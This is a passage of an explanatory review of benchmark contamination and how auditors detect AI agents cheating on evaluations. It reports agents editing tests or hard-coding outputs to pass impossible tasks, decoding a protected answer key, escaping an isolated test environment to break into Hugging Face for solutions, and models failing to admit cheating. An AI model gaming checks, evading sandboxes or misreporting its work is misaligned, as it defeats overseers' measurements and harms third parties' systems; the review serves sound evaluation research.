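Some researchers have tried to remove such differences from the comparison texts, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the resulting tests detect little. Others compare a published article with its unpublished drafts. But once an article is published, other pages may quote or discuss it, so a model can become familiar with the article without training on it. This objection matters less to someone auditing a benchmark than to someone suing over copyright, because a model that learned the answers from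 a page discussing the test has still been exposed to them.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof. Two rely on random strings and watermarks that designers plant in advance. The third is getting the model to reproduce a long passage that it would almost never produce without having seen it.

### The order of the questions

Many tests also contain a random choice that nobody planted on purpose, namely the order of the questions. In 2023 Oren and colleagues proposed a check based on it. The idea is as follows:

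1. Calculate the probability that the model assigns to the questions in their published order.
2. Shuffle the questions and calculate it again, say 999 times.
3. See where the published order ranks among the 1,000.

If the published order is arbitrary and a model never saw the file, that order is no more likely to rank first than any other, so the chance that it does is at most 1 in 1,000. The argument is the same as for a planted string, with possible orders in place of possible strings, and even ten questions have 3,628,800 possible orders.

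The argument fails if the order isn't arbitrary. When a test groups its questions by subject, each question helps to predict the next, and any good model will assign a higher probability to the published order than to a random one. The auditor can avoid this by shuffling only within each subject. The check also requires the model's probabilities, which developers of commercial models often don't provide. And it can miss a model that was trained on the same questions one at a time in random order.

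### Models that write out the test

Some models go further and write out the test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, answered a problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. It then wrote out the next four problems in their published order, with the reference solutions, although none of the four was in the prompt. It also reproduced a typing error, "examble".

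The order of the problems is evidence here too. A model that had learned the problems from scattered web pages might reproduce them all, but it would have no basis for predicting which one came next in the test. So ERNIE had probably trained on the test file or on a copy that kept its order.

The table shows the share of each test that the models wrote out. A question counts only if the model reproduced its full text, any answer options and the reference answer, apart from differences in capitals and spacing.

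| Test | ERNIE-5.5-Flash | MiMo-V2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 73.8% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| GPQA-Main | 34.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WinoGrande | 14.4% | 13.8% | 12.7% | 12.6% |
| HumanEval+ | 6.1% | 7.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

The WinoGrande figures are a false alarm. The test pairs sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can write the other without having seen it. All four models do this at about the same rate, including the two with few matches elsewhere, which suggests the cause is the test, not the training data.

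HumanEval+ shows the opposite error. It contains essentially the same problems as HumanEval with more thorough checks, so ERNIE must have been exposed to far more than 6.1% of them. The strict rule probably misses them because the reference code differs between the two versions. A low figure in this table is weak evidence that a model had no earlier exposure.

Recall can also show up while a model works on a task. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a task from Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work at a command line. The task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and doesn't specify how high or low each voice may go. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. A musician could guess typical ranges, so one example proves little. But the model listed rules that seemed to come from hidden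 tests on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 of 66 for its predecessor. In an earlier study by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, the model kept following such a rule even after they edited the task to contradict it, which good guessing can't easily explain.

### How OpenAI extracted fixes from SWE-bench Verified

In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 try to get details of each task from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's ID, description, reference fix and hidden tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns and could change its approach after each reply. After every turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information had appeared. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them in its prompts, a second judge checked the most serious cases for hints. OpenAI staff then reviewed the examples it published.

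The three published examples differ in strength. Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID "django__django-11099", which consists of the project's name and a number. It replied that Django's rule for valid usernames wrongly allowed a line break at the end, and gave the corrected rule, the file and the line numbers of the change. The ID contains nothing about usernames, so the ceiling for this reply is practically zero.

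GPT-5.2 received part of the task description, which said that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It produced the exact condition used in the fix, which also checks for a missing password. This is less surprising, because that text contained half of the condition and an experienced Django programmer might have added the other half.

Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines of code and a comment word for word from Astropy, an astronomy library. The fix deleted these lines, so they were in the public code before it, and a model taking the test receives that code anyway. The prompt had also described what the fix changed. This shows that Claude had memorised part of Astropy, but it is weak evidence that Claude had seen the fix.

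OpenAI concluded that all three models had trained on at least some of the problems and solutions. It doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, so the audit shows contamination but not its extent. OpenAI's results from the same procedure on SWE-Bench Pro offer a rough comparison. It found fewer and milder cases there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. This makes it less likely that the procedure itself produces convincing signs of recall. OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation because so many of its tasks are broken.

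### Searching the training data

If the training data is public, an auditor can search it for the test directly. The main obstacle is the data's size. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a compressed index that takes up 44% as much space as the text it covers and can count exact matches within seconds. They indexed about 46 terabytes of text from two training datasets and three web crawls from early 2025, which took 50 days on a single machine.

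They then searched the text for questions from 24 benchmarks. For each question, they took every 50-character piece that begins at the start of a word and calculated the share of pieces that occur anywhere in the text. They called a question clean if this share was below 20%, dirty if it was at least 80%, and suspicious in between. A question with 40 pieces is dirty if at least 32 of them occur in the text, even if they are on different pages.

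Twelve of the benchmarks had more than trivial contamination. The highest rate was about 40%, for SQuAD, a reading test in which models answer questions about a passage. But for reading tests, Xu and colleagues searched for the passages, not the questions. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a model trained on Wikipedia wasn't necessarily trained on the test's questions. The matches on other kinds of test are more worrying, because most of the matching questions appeared with the correct answer.

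A match in a web crawl also doesn't show that a particular model trained on the page, since developers filter crawls before using them. The auditor needs the model's own training data to show that.

A German research consortium published such data with its model Soofi S in 2026, and readers soon found a leak. One dataset was supposed to contain reworded questions from the training portions of 25 benchmarks. It also contained reworded questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, in English and German. The developers confirmed this in a revised version of their report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). GPQA has no training portion, but its single file is labeled "train" on the website that hosts it, and the developers' software selected files by this label. The same mistake had let in three other benchmarks, which they hadn't used to evaluate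 the model.

During the last main phase of training, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, a gain of 22 questions. The developers had been tracking the score and noticed nothing odd. It rose gradually, with no jump when the leaked questions entered the training data, and the HumanEval score rose by more, 18.3 points. Nobody knows how much the GPQA-Diamond score would have risen without the leak, and finding out would require repeating this phase with the leaked questions removed.

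The developers withdrew the GPQA scores and removed the questions from the dataset. They now check each dataset against a list based on its original publication, which would have prevented this mistake. They also search the training data for word sequences from the tests, but this search could easily have missed these questions because they were reworded.

### Reworded questions

Paraphrased and translated questions can get past searches for matching text. Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes, has shown that they also get past filters that compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

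*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* looked for such near-copies in the public training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers calculated embeddings for 1% of the data from the main training stage and all the data from the later stages. They then searched for the passages closest to each test question and had a language model judge whether a sample of those passages were equivalent to the question. They found near-copies of 78% of the problems from CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, although Olmo 3's developers had tried to remove test data.

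The researchers acknowledge that some near-copies may have arisen independently, because people often set similar programming exercises. Whether a near-copy came from the test doesn't affect a model's score, but it matters if the auditor wants to accuse someone of leaking the test.

They also found exact copies of about half of the ZebraLogic puzzles in the data for reinforcement learning, the final training stage. Olmo 3's score on these puzzles rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and the researchers think that training on the puzzles probably caused the rise. But the score had risen by more than ten points in the previous stage, whose data contained no copies, so other training could also explain the later rise.

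The earlier training experiments provide better evidence, because the researchers trained on copies of only half of a test's questions. On some tests, Olmo 3's accuracy rose by about 20% on both halves. When they mixed near-copies with clean data at a realistic rate, accuracy still rose by around 15%. Scores on related tests mostly didn't improve, so the model had apparently gone beyond memorising answers and learned how to do that particular test, without gaining the general skill.

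Contamination is harder to correct for if leaked questions also help a model answer the rest of the test, because removing those questions from the score doesn't remove that help.

### How much exposure raises a score

Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, measured the effect of three kinds of leak. They trained an open model, Mistral 7B, on general instructions mixed with leaked questions, each repeated three times, and compared it with a version trained only on general instructions.

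| Leaked material | TruthfulQA, without and with leak | MMLU, without and with leak |
|---|---|---|
| The test questions | 28.7%, 97.6% | 45.1%, 89.2% |
| Reworded test questions | 24.9%, 97.1% | 43.4%, 87.5% |
| Other questions from the same benchmark | 26.9%, 86.1% | 40.6%, 47.5% |

Training on reworded test questions raised scores about as much as training on the exact ones. More surprisingly, the last row shows that the model gained 59 points on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, without seeing any of the questions in the test. TruthfulQA's questions probably share patterns that a model can learn, so part of this gain is an artefact of those patterns. On MMLU, which covers many subjects, training on some of the questions helped much less with the others.

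Chai and colleagues also show why an auditor can't solve the problem by filtering out leaked questions with membership inference. Suppose half of a test has leaked, and the filter finds 80% of the leaked questions without removing any clean ones. A sixth of the remaining questions are leaked. If the model gets 45% of clean questions and 89% of leaked ones right, it will score about 52% on the filtered test instead of 45%.

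These experiments added the leaked test late, in a short round of extra training. A test that leaks into the much larger main stage of training may have less effect. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test, which has 5,000 competition problems. Scores barely changed with up to about ten copies, rose sharply at around 100, and reached the maximum at 3,162.

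The largest model, with 344 million parameters, trained on about 7 billion tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of its data. The same 100 copies would make up about 0.0005% of the 27 trillion tokens used for Soofi S. Schaeffer and colleagues found that adding fresh data weakens the effect of a leak, but that larger models gain more from the same number of copies. This makes it hard to say how many copies would matter for a current commercial model.

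Their models gained nothing on reworded problems, never getting more than 0.04% right. This seems to conflict with the results for Olmo 3 and Mistral. A likely reason is that these tiny models couldn't do the mathematics at all and could only recite a solution, whereas a more capable model can adapt one it has seen.

Raising a model's temperature, which controls how often it picks a less probable token, also easily disrupts recited solutions. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the score of a model that had seen 1,000 copies by a factor of 40, to the level of a model that had seen none. If a model continues a memorised solution correctly with a probability of 99% per token, it has only a 13% chance of getting through 200 tokens without an error, and a model that can't do the mathematics can't recover from one. A sharp drop in score at a higher temperature is therefore a possible warning sign, although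 temperature can also hurt a weak model that is working the problems out rather than reciting.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes counting every leaked question as wrong, a simpler correction for a model that has already been trained. This lowers ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6% and moves it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average falls only from 78.0% to 76.5%.

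The 16.6-point drop doesn't measure how much the leak raised ERNIE's score, because the model might have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, its score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%, but the questions it didn't write out make up only 19.9% of the test. It got about 86% of those right, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. On OpenBookQA the figures are 97% and 99%. Either ERNIE can solve most of these questions without having seen them, or it has also seen the ones it didn't write out, or the leaked questions helped it with the others, as happened with Olmo 3. Testing ERNIE on new questions could help distinguish these explanations.

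### Newly written tests

An early example of this approach is GSM1k, a set of new school arithmetic problems that Hugh Zhang and colleagues modelled on GSM8K and described in 2024. A model that does clearly worse on the new problems may have memorised the old ones.

The old and new question sets have to be equally difficult, which is hard to ensure. They also have to be large. With 1,000 questions in each and scores around 80%, chance alone can produce a gap of 3.5 points. Comparing several models helps when the sets may differ in difficulty. If the new questions are harder, every model should lose points, and one that had memorised the old questions should lose more than the rest.

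MaxxBench, from 2026, takes 89 existing programming tasks and changes their requirements or starting code. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper treats these drops as a sign that the models are tuned to familiar tasks. But the two drops are similar, and the changed tasks may be harder. Without scores from a model known not to have seen the original tasks, the result can't distinguish these explanations.

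Another approach is to sort questions by date and see whether scores fall for those newer than the model's training data. Scores can fall even if the model never saw the older questions, because it may not know about discoveries made or software released after its training. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the common view that such a fall is a sign of contamination.

A new test also stays new only until somebody publishes it or developers train on it.

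### Secret and double-blind tests

Keeping a test secret is difficult when the model is secret too. Either the evaluators send their questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could store them, or the developer gives them the model. Evaluators have usually relied on contracts and on promises not to store the questions.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial that avoids this choice. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain that a Gemini Flash Lite model and the test questions both went into a secure computing environment on Google's cloud. The evaluators couldn't see the model's parameters, Google couldn't see the questions, and both sides could verify these restrictions cryptographically. The partners included AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. According to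 OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the questions came from unpublished sets held by the Singapore institute and MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks.

The announcement describes the method but gives no scores. The method keeps a test from leaking when it is used, so evaluators can reuse the questions on later models. It can't undo an earlier leak or stop a developer from training on similar questions. Published scores still reveal a little about the answers, as they do on a leaderboard.

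### Whether private tests stay useful for longer

If contamination were the main reason for high scores, models should take longer to master tests whose questions are private. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, examined the related question of which of 60 text benchmarks had become saturated. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close together, near the highest level reached so far, for it to tell them apart. Nearly half of the benchmarks were saturated, and older ones were more likely to be, but keeping the questions private made little difference.

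This suggests that contamination isn't the main reason the top models end up with similar scores. The evidence is weak, however, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If each private test had an even chance of being saturated, all four would escape saturation about 6% of the time by luck. Even that result would not be significant at the usual 5% level, so a sample this small could hardly have shown that keeping tests private helps.

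The measure of saturation is also indirect. Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error. To keep a few very large tests from dominating the results, they calculate that error as if each test had only the square root of its real number of questions. Their index, which runs from 0 to 1, is exp(−R²), where R is the gap in standard errors. If the best model scores 90% on a 1,000-question test and the fifth-best scores 85%, the index is about 0.70, at the top of the range they call moderate. With the ordinary standard error it would be close to zero, because a five-point gap on 1,000 questions is unlikely to be luck.

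Contamination can also shift this index in either direction. If every leading model has trained on the test, their scores cluster near the top. If only one has, as with ERNIE among the four base models, its score moves away from the others and the test looks less saturated.

Keeping test questions private also protects only against a model having seen those questions. A developer could still raise the model's score by training it on published questions of the same kind, as happened with Mistral on TruthfulQA. Similar rates of saturation on public and private tests therefore wouldn't show that the high scores reflect general skill.

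## Finding answers that reach an agent during the test

Keeping a test's questions private doesn't help if an agent can get the answers while taking the test. An agent might look up a published solution or interfere with the program that marks its work. This can happen even when the test is newer than the model, so searching the training data won't reveal it. An auditor can instead read the record of each run and use controls to check what the scoring program accepts and what the agent does when it can't succeed honestly.

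### An agent that does nothing

On a multiple-choice test, the chance level is the score expected from guessing. A task like rebooking a flight has no obvious chance level, but an auditor can run a null agent, a program that does nothing useful, and see what score it gets.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran a null agent on the airline part of tau-bench, in which agents handle customers' requests under an airline's rules. The null agent returned only empty responses and passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%. The null agent did so well because some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A good agent refuses these requests, but the scoring program also accepts an empty response.

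This doesn't make the GPT-4o agent worse than useless. Suppose 38 of 100 tasks call for a refusal. An agent that completes 31 of the other 62 tasks but correctly refuses only 4 of the 38 forbidden requests would score 35. The total doesn't show that this agent can do things the null agent can't, or that it makes mistakes no airline would tolerate. Subtracting 38 from every score doesn't help, because this agent would end up with −3. It would be better to report the tasks that the null agent passes separately, and to count a refusal only if the agent looked up the ticket and explained the rule.

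A test can be faulty even if a null agent scores zero on it, because a program that does slightly more might still pass without doing the work. Some scoring programs only check whether the right answer appears somewhere in the response, so Zhu and colleagues advise test designers to make sure an agent can't pass by listing every possible answer. They also found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, seven had faults in the scoring and seven had faults in the tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a 2026 audit, a team at Berkeley got near-perfect scores on most of ten prominent agent benchmarks without solving any tasks.

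These results show what the scoring programs would accept. They don't show whether any model that people actually tested took advantage of it.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

One way to find out is to give agents tasks that they can't pass honestly. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made such tasks from two programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified, by changing the tests that check a solution so that they contradict the task's description. They did this in two ways:

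- In a one-off change, a single test demands the wrong result. If the description implies that a function should return 2 for some input, the changed test demands 3.
- In a conflicting change, the original test stays and a copy demands a different result for the same input.

A program that follows the description fails either way, so an honest agent scores zero and any agent that passes must have cheated. The agents could read and edit the tests, but they were instructed not to edit them, and to stop and explain the problem if the tests contradicted the description. Some agents edited the tests anyway, and others wrote code tailored to the tests.

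A year later, Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran three newer Claude models on the LiveCodeBench tasks. The table shows how often models passed.

| Model | Impossible tasks | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench, one-off | 76% |
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench, conflicting | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | SWE-bench, conflicting | 50% |
| o3 | SWE-bench, conflicting | 49% |
| GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench, one-off | 2.9% |
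| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, both kinds | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, both kinds | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, both kinds | 1.7% |

Sonnet 5.5 passed 43% of the one-off tasks and none of the conflicting ones. The two studies used different set-ups, so the last three rows aren't directly comparable with the others. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, but in the newer results Sonnet 5.5 cheated far more than the stronger Opus 5.5.

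A language model wrote the changed tests, and some of them were faulty. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran each changed test on the original correct fix and on an empty fix, which is what a null agent would submit. They discarded the test if either passed, which removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. This check misses tests so broken that nothing passes them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a later study that reuses the benchmark, leaves out 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the changed test files don't work. If no agent could pass the broken tasks, GPT-5's 76% on the one-off tasks would be about 90% of the working ones. But agents could edit the test files, so they may have got some of the broken ones to run.

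Cheating rates depended heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest instructions and 1% under the strictest. For o3, the rates were over 85% and 33%. The strictest instructions were to stop if the tests were wrong. The loosest were to follow the description and also pass all the tests, which is impossible on these tasks, so the 92% mostly shows which of two incompatible orders GPT-5 obeyed.

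Letting agents end the task by asking for a human also reduced cheating. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also lowered scores on the original tasks.

### From impossible tasks to ordinary ones

One would expect agents to cheat less on ordinary tasks, where they can succeed honestly, than on impossible ones, where they can only fail or cheat.

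In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. Nine have tests that reject some correct answers or contradict the problem, so some of the nine, but not all, are nearly impossible to pass honestly. The agents clearly cheated on 22 to 44% of the nine and on 0.7 to 2.1% of the other 145. The higher rates are very imprecise because they come from nine problems (4 out of 9 is compatible with a true rate from 14 to 79%), but the difference is too large to be luck.

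The lower rates depend on a narrow definition of cheating. On another 20.7% of the ordinary problems, Anthropic's Claude Code submitted a program that used a rough rule to pass some tests without solving the problem in general. Gabor and colleagues treat this as misbehaviour but not clear cheating, because it might be an honest best effort.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched runs on 498 ordinary SWE-bench Verified tasks for code that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. It found five cases for OpenAI's o4-mini and none for GPT-5, which passed 76% of the one-off impossible versions of the benchmark's tasks. CAISI may have missed some cases, and its scoring program restored the original tests before marking, so agents could not gain by editing them. Even so, the 76% rate on impossible tasks would have greatly overpredicted how often GPT-5 did this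 on the ordinary ones.

A model's cheating rate on one kind of faulty task doesn't predict its rate on another. GPT-5 cheated on about 44% of the nine problems with faulty tests, but with a full set of tools it cheated on almost none of the LiveCodeBench tasks that Zhong and colleagues had made impossible. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to hard-code a correct answer that doesn't match the test's expected answer than to hard-code a wrong one.

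Impossible tasks don't always produce the most cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges classified 57.1% of the final solutions as cheating. The rate was 72.5% when the data contained near-duplicates that an agent could exploit, but 16.3% on a classification task with no real signal to find. Some of the exploitation of near-duplicates may be carelessness, since human researchers often leave duplicates in their data without noticing. Cheating rates also vary widely among ordinary tasks. Kouremetis and colleagues cite results from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, in which models cheated in 0.7% of runs on general tasks and in over 30% on research engineering tasks.

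An auditor therefore can't use how often a model cheats on impossible tasks to correct its score on an ordinary test. That rate matters most when some of the test's own tasks are broken. If a tenth of the tasks can't be passed honestly, and a model passes half of those by cheating, its score rises by five percentage points.

Impossible tasks can also be used to test a detector, because every pass is a known case of cheating. When Zhong and colleagues gave two Claude models the records of such passes, the models detected 86 to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42 to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. Some agents had given plausible excuses, such as the need to keep the code compatible with older versions, and the reviewing model accepted them.

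### Reading the record of a run

A run's record contains the agent's messages, its commands and their results. Submitting a correct random flag proves that the agent had access to it, and the record often shows how the agent got it.

Reading a small sample of runs is not enough to find rare cheating. If 0.3% of runs involve cheating, someone who reads 100 of them at random has a 74% chance of finding none. CAISI therefore has language models read all the records. Several models review each record alongside the intended solution. They rate their confidence in any suspected cheating from 1 to 10 and list the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reports detections with an average confidence of at least 5, and people checked every case of successful cheating.

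Kouremetis and colleagues found that their reviewing model often missed evidence in records of more than 100 messages. They added a program that searches for suspicious commands and phrases, had the model reconsider cases where it disagreed with the program, and left the remaining disagreements to a person.

Records can also reveal faults unrelated to the model's conduct. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, collected 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks and used language models to search part of them. In eight runs on AssistantBench, a test of web research, the agent had found the official answer online. On tau-bench, the leak was in a scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. This scaffold was part of the benchmark's official code and used actual test tasks as worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying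 for the runs, and they excluded the results.

Asking the model whether it cheated doesn't work well, though it would take less effort. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either.

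Even a clean record can't rule out memorisation. A model that memorised a published solution during training can carry out the steps, and the record will look like skilled work.

### 0.3% or 37.1%

Cybench consists of hacking exercises from past competitions, many of which have published solutions. Two audits of the benchmark gave very different figures for cheating. Hamin and Edelman reported that at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs contained a success due to cheating. In July 2026, Kouremetis and colleagues, of the security company Dreadnode, reported that 37.1% of passes involved cheating.

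The rates differ partly because they have different denominators. CAISI found four cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, and divided by all runs, including failures. Kouremetis and colleagues divided by passes, and 78 of their 210 passes involved cheating. Dividing those 78 by all 506 runs gives 15.4%, which reduces the gap from a factor of about 120 to about 50.

The definitions also differ. CAISI counted a run only if the agent succeeded because it had cheated. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any pass in which the agent had tried to cheat, including by searching the web for the competition's name. An agent that searched, found nothing useful and then solved the exercise itself would count in their figure but not in CAISI's.

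Kouremetis and colleagues also gave their agents more opportunity to find solutions. They supplied tools for searching the web and reading pages, and the instructions in these runs didn't forbid looking up solutions. A pass that relies on a published solution is weak evidence of hacking skill, whether or not the search was forbidden. For measurement, it therefore makes sense that NIST, of which CAISI is part, doesn't require a broken rule before it calls something cheating, though one could object that using permitted tools isn't cheating because they are among the stated inputs.

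Kouremetis and colleagues repeated the runs with two sets of rules. One required agents to solve the exercise legitimately and barred them from looking up the solution. The other listed the prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure. The table reports these results with a common denominator and adds figures from AISI's own hacking exercises, which have explicit rules. The Decoder, a news site, gives the AISI rates for five models, with 475 runs each.

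| Audit and rules | What counts | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Passes due to cheating | 0.3% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no rule | Passes with any attempt to cheat | 15.4% |
| Same, told not to look up solutions | Passes with any attempt to cheat | 6.2% |
| Same, threatened with failure | Passes with any attempt to cheat | 2.2% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no rule | All attempts to cheat | 33.0% |
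| Same, told not to look up solutions | All attempts to cheat | 18.6% |
| Same, threatened with failure | All attempts to cheat | 8.5% |
| AISI | All attempts to cheat | 7.8% to 14.1% |

The attempt rates in the Dreadnode study are close to AISI's when a rule is in place, although the exercises differ. CAISI also noticed that failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. So most of the gap between 0.3% and 37.1% could come from differences in what the auditors counted and what they allowed.

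Differences in the models and tasks probably explain some of the rest. CAISI's logs covered models from 2025 or earlier, and CAISI found passes due to cheating for only two of them. The 22 models in the Dreadnode study were mostly newer, and they attempted only the 23 exercises of medium difficulty, while CAISI used all 40. CAISI hasn't published the number of runs per model, so its rate for GPT-5 alone is unknown. CAISI also calls its figure a lower bound.

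Rules changed the kind of cheating as well as the amount. Agents searched the web for solutions in 161 runs without a rule and in 25 with the threat, while the number of runs in which they looked for answers in the test's own set-up rose from 15 to 20.

### How much cheating adds to a score

Kouremetis and colleagues recommend reporting only clean passes, those with no sign of cheating. In the runs without a rule, models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average and 26.1% cleanly. The paper attributes the whole 15-point gap to cheating and describes GPT-5.4's score as inflated fivefold, because only 2 of its 10 passes were clean.

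This overstates the effect, because a model that cheated on an exercise might have been able to solve it without cheating. When GPT-5.4 was told to work legitimately, it passed 9 exercises cleanly. Claude Opus 4.8's clean passes rose from 8 to 20. The average clean rate rose to 36.0% with the first rule and was 34.4% with the stricter one. If these are fair estimates of what the models could do unaided, cheating had added roughly six points to the average score rather than 15.

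The estimate is rough because each model attempted each exercise only once per set of rules, and Kouremetis and colleagues calculate that two runs of the same model can differ by about 4 of the 23 exercises by chance. Some of the apparently clean passes may also have come from undetected cheating or from solutions memorised in training.

A better way to measure the effect is to block the leak and rerun the affected tasks. Anthropic did this for some of its results on BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web.

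### Answers in the search results

Evaluators can't forbid web searches on BrowseComp, because searching is the skill it measures. But people have quoted its questions and answers in papers and blog posts, and an agent that searches for a question may find the answer there.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage. In the mildest, the search results show only the benchmark's name or a question's ID. In the next, a page gives context about the question that narrows the search. In the most serious, a page contains both the question and its answer, so the agent only has to copy it.

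Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp with several agents working together. Its post *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports 11 problems where the answer came from benchmark materials. Nine were ordinary leaks. In the other two, the model suspected that the question came from a test, identified the test, and obtained the protected answer key. According to The Decoder, the key it decoded contained the answers to all 1,266 questions.

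With a single agent, Anthropic's improved check flagged only three problems. A group of agents reads more pages, so it has more chances to find a leak.

Anthropic then blocked the leaked sources and reran the 11 problems. Opus 4.6 still got 8 right, so its score fell only 0.24 points, from 86.81% to 86.57%, according to its system card, a document describing Anthropic's tests of the model. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the score would have fallen by 0.87 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had 11 flagged problems but got only 5 right on the rerun, and Anthropic lowered its score from 82.62% to 82.07%.

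These corrections are tiny, but the two unusual cases still matter. Evaluators can block the pages they know cause ordinary leaks, but a model that deliberately searches for the answer key may find a copy they haven't listed. With the whole key, the model could in principle answer every question in the test.

### A sealed test that wasn't sealed

If a test doesn't need the web, cutting the agent off from it can keep the agent from finding answers there, but only if the isolation holds. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that isolation had failed during an internal test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can carry out advanced hacking. The test environment had no direct internet access, but a group of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, got onto the internet anyway. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, might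 have the solutions, then broke into its systems and took them.

OpenAI had turned off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. Its security team noticed the unusual activity, and Hugging Face independently detected the intrusion and stopped it.

An auditor who relied on the test's description would have left the internet out of the stated inputs and set the ceiling too low. A high score would then have looked like skill at the exercises. Isolation is an assumption in the calculation, so evaluators need to check it during the run, for example by monitoring network traffic from outside the agent's environment.

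Because the models stole the solutions, their answers were no evidence that they could do those particular exercises. But the models had to break into real, defended systems to get the solutions, so the incident is no reason to think they were poor hackers. Copying an answer from a blog post, by contrast, takes hardly any skill.

In a less serious case at AISI, a configuration mistake made a hacking exercise impossible. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually used an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and failed, and no information leaked. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

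## Ruling out false alarms and identifying the leak

A score above the ceiling may only mean that the ceiling is too low. This happened on CIFAR-10, where a legitimate image classifier made fewer errors than the supposed minimum, which was based on people's votes about shrunken pictures. The mistake is even easier to make when people assume a task is impossible without calculating a ceiling. In three well-known cases, AI models extracted information that hardly anyone thought the pictures contained, and researchers looked for a leak.

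### Sex from a photograph of the retina

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained neural networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The networks could tell men from women with an AUC of 0.97, although eye doctors knew of no feature in such photographs that would distinguish the sexes.

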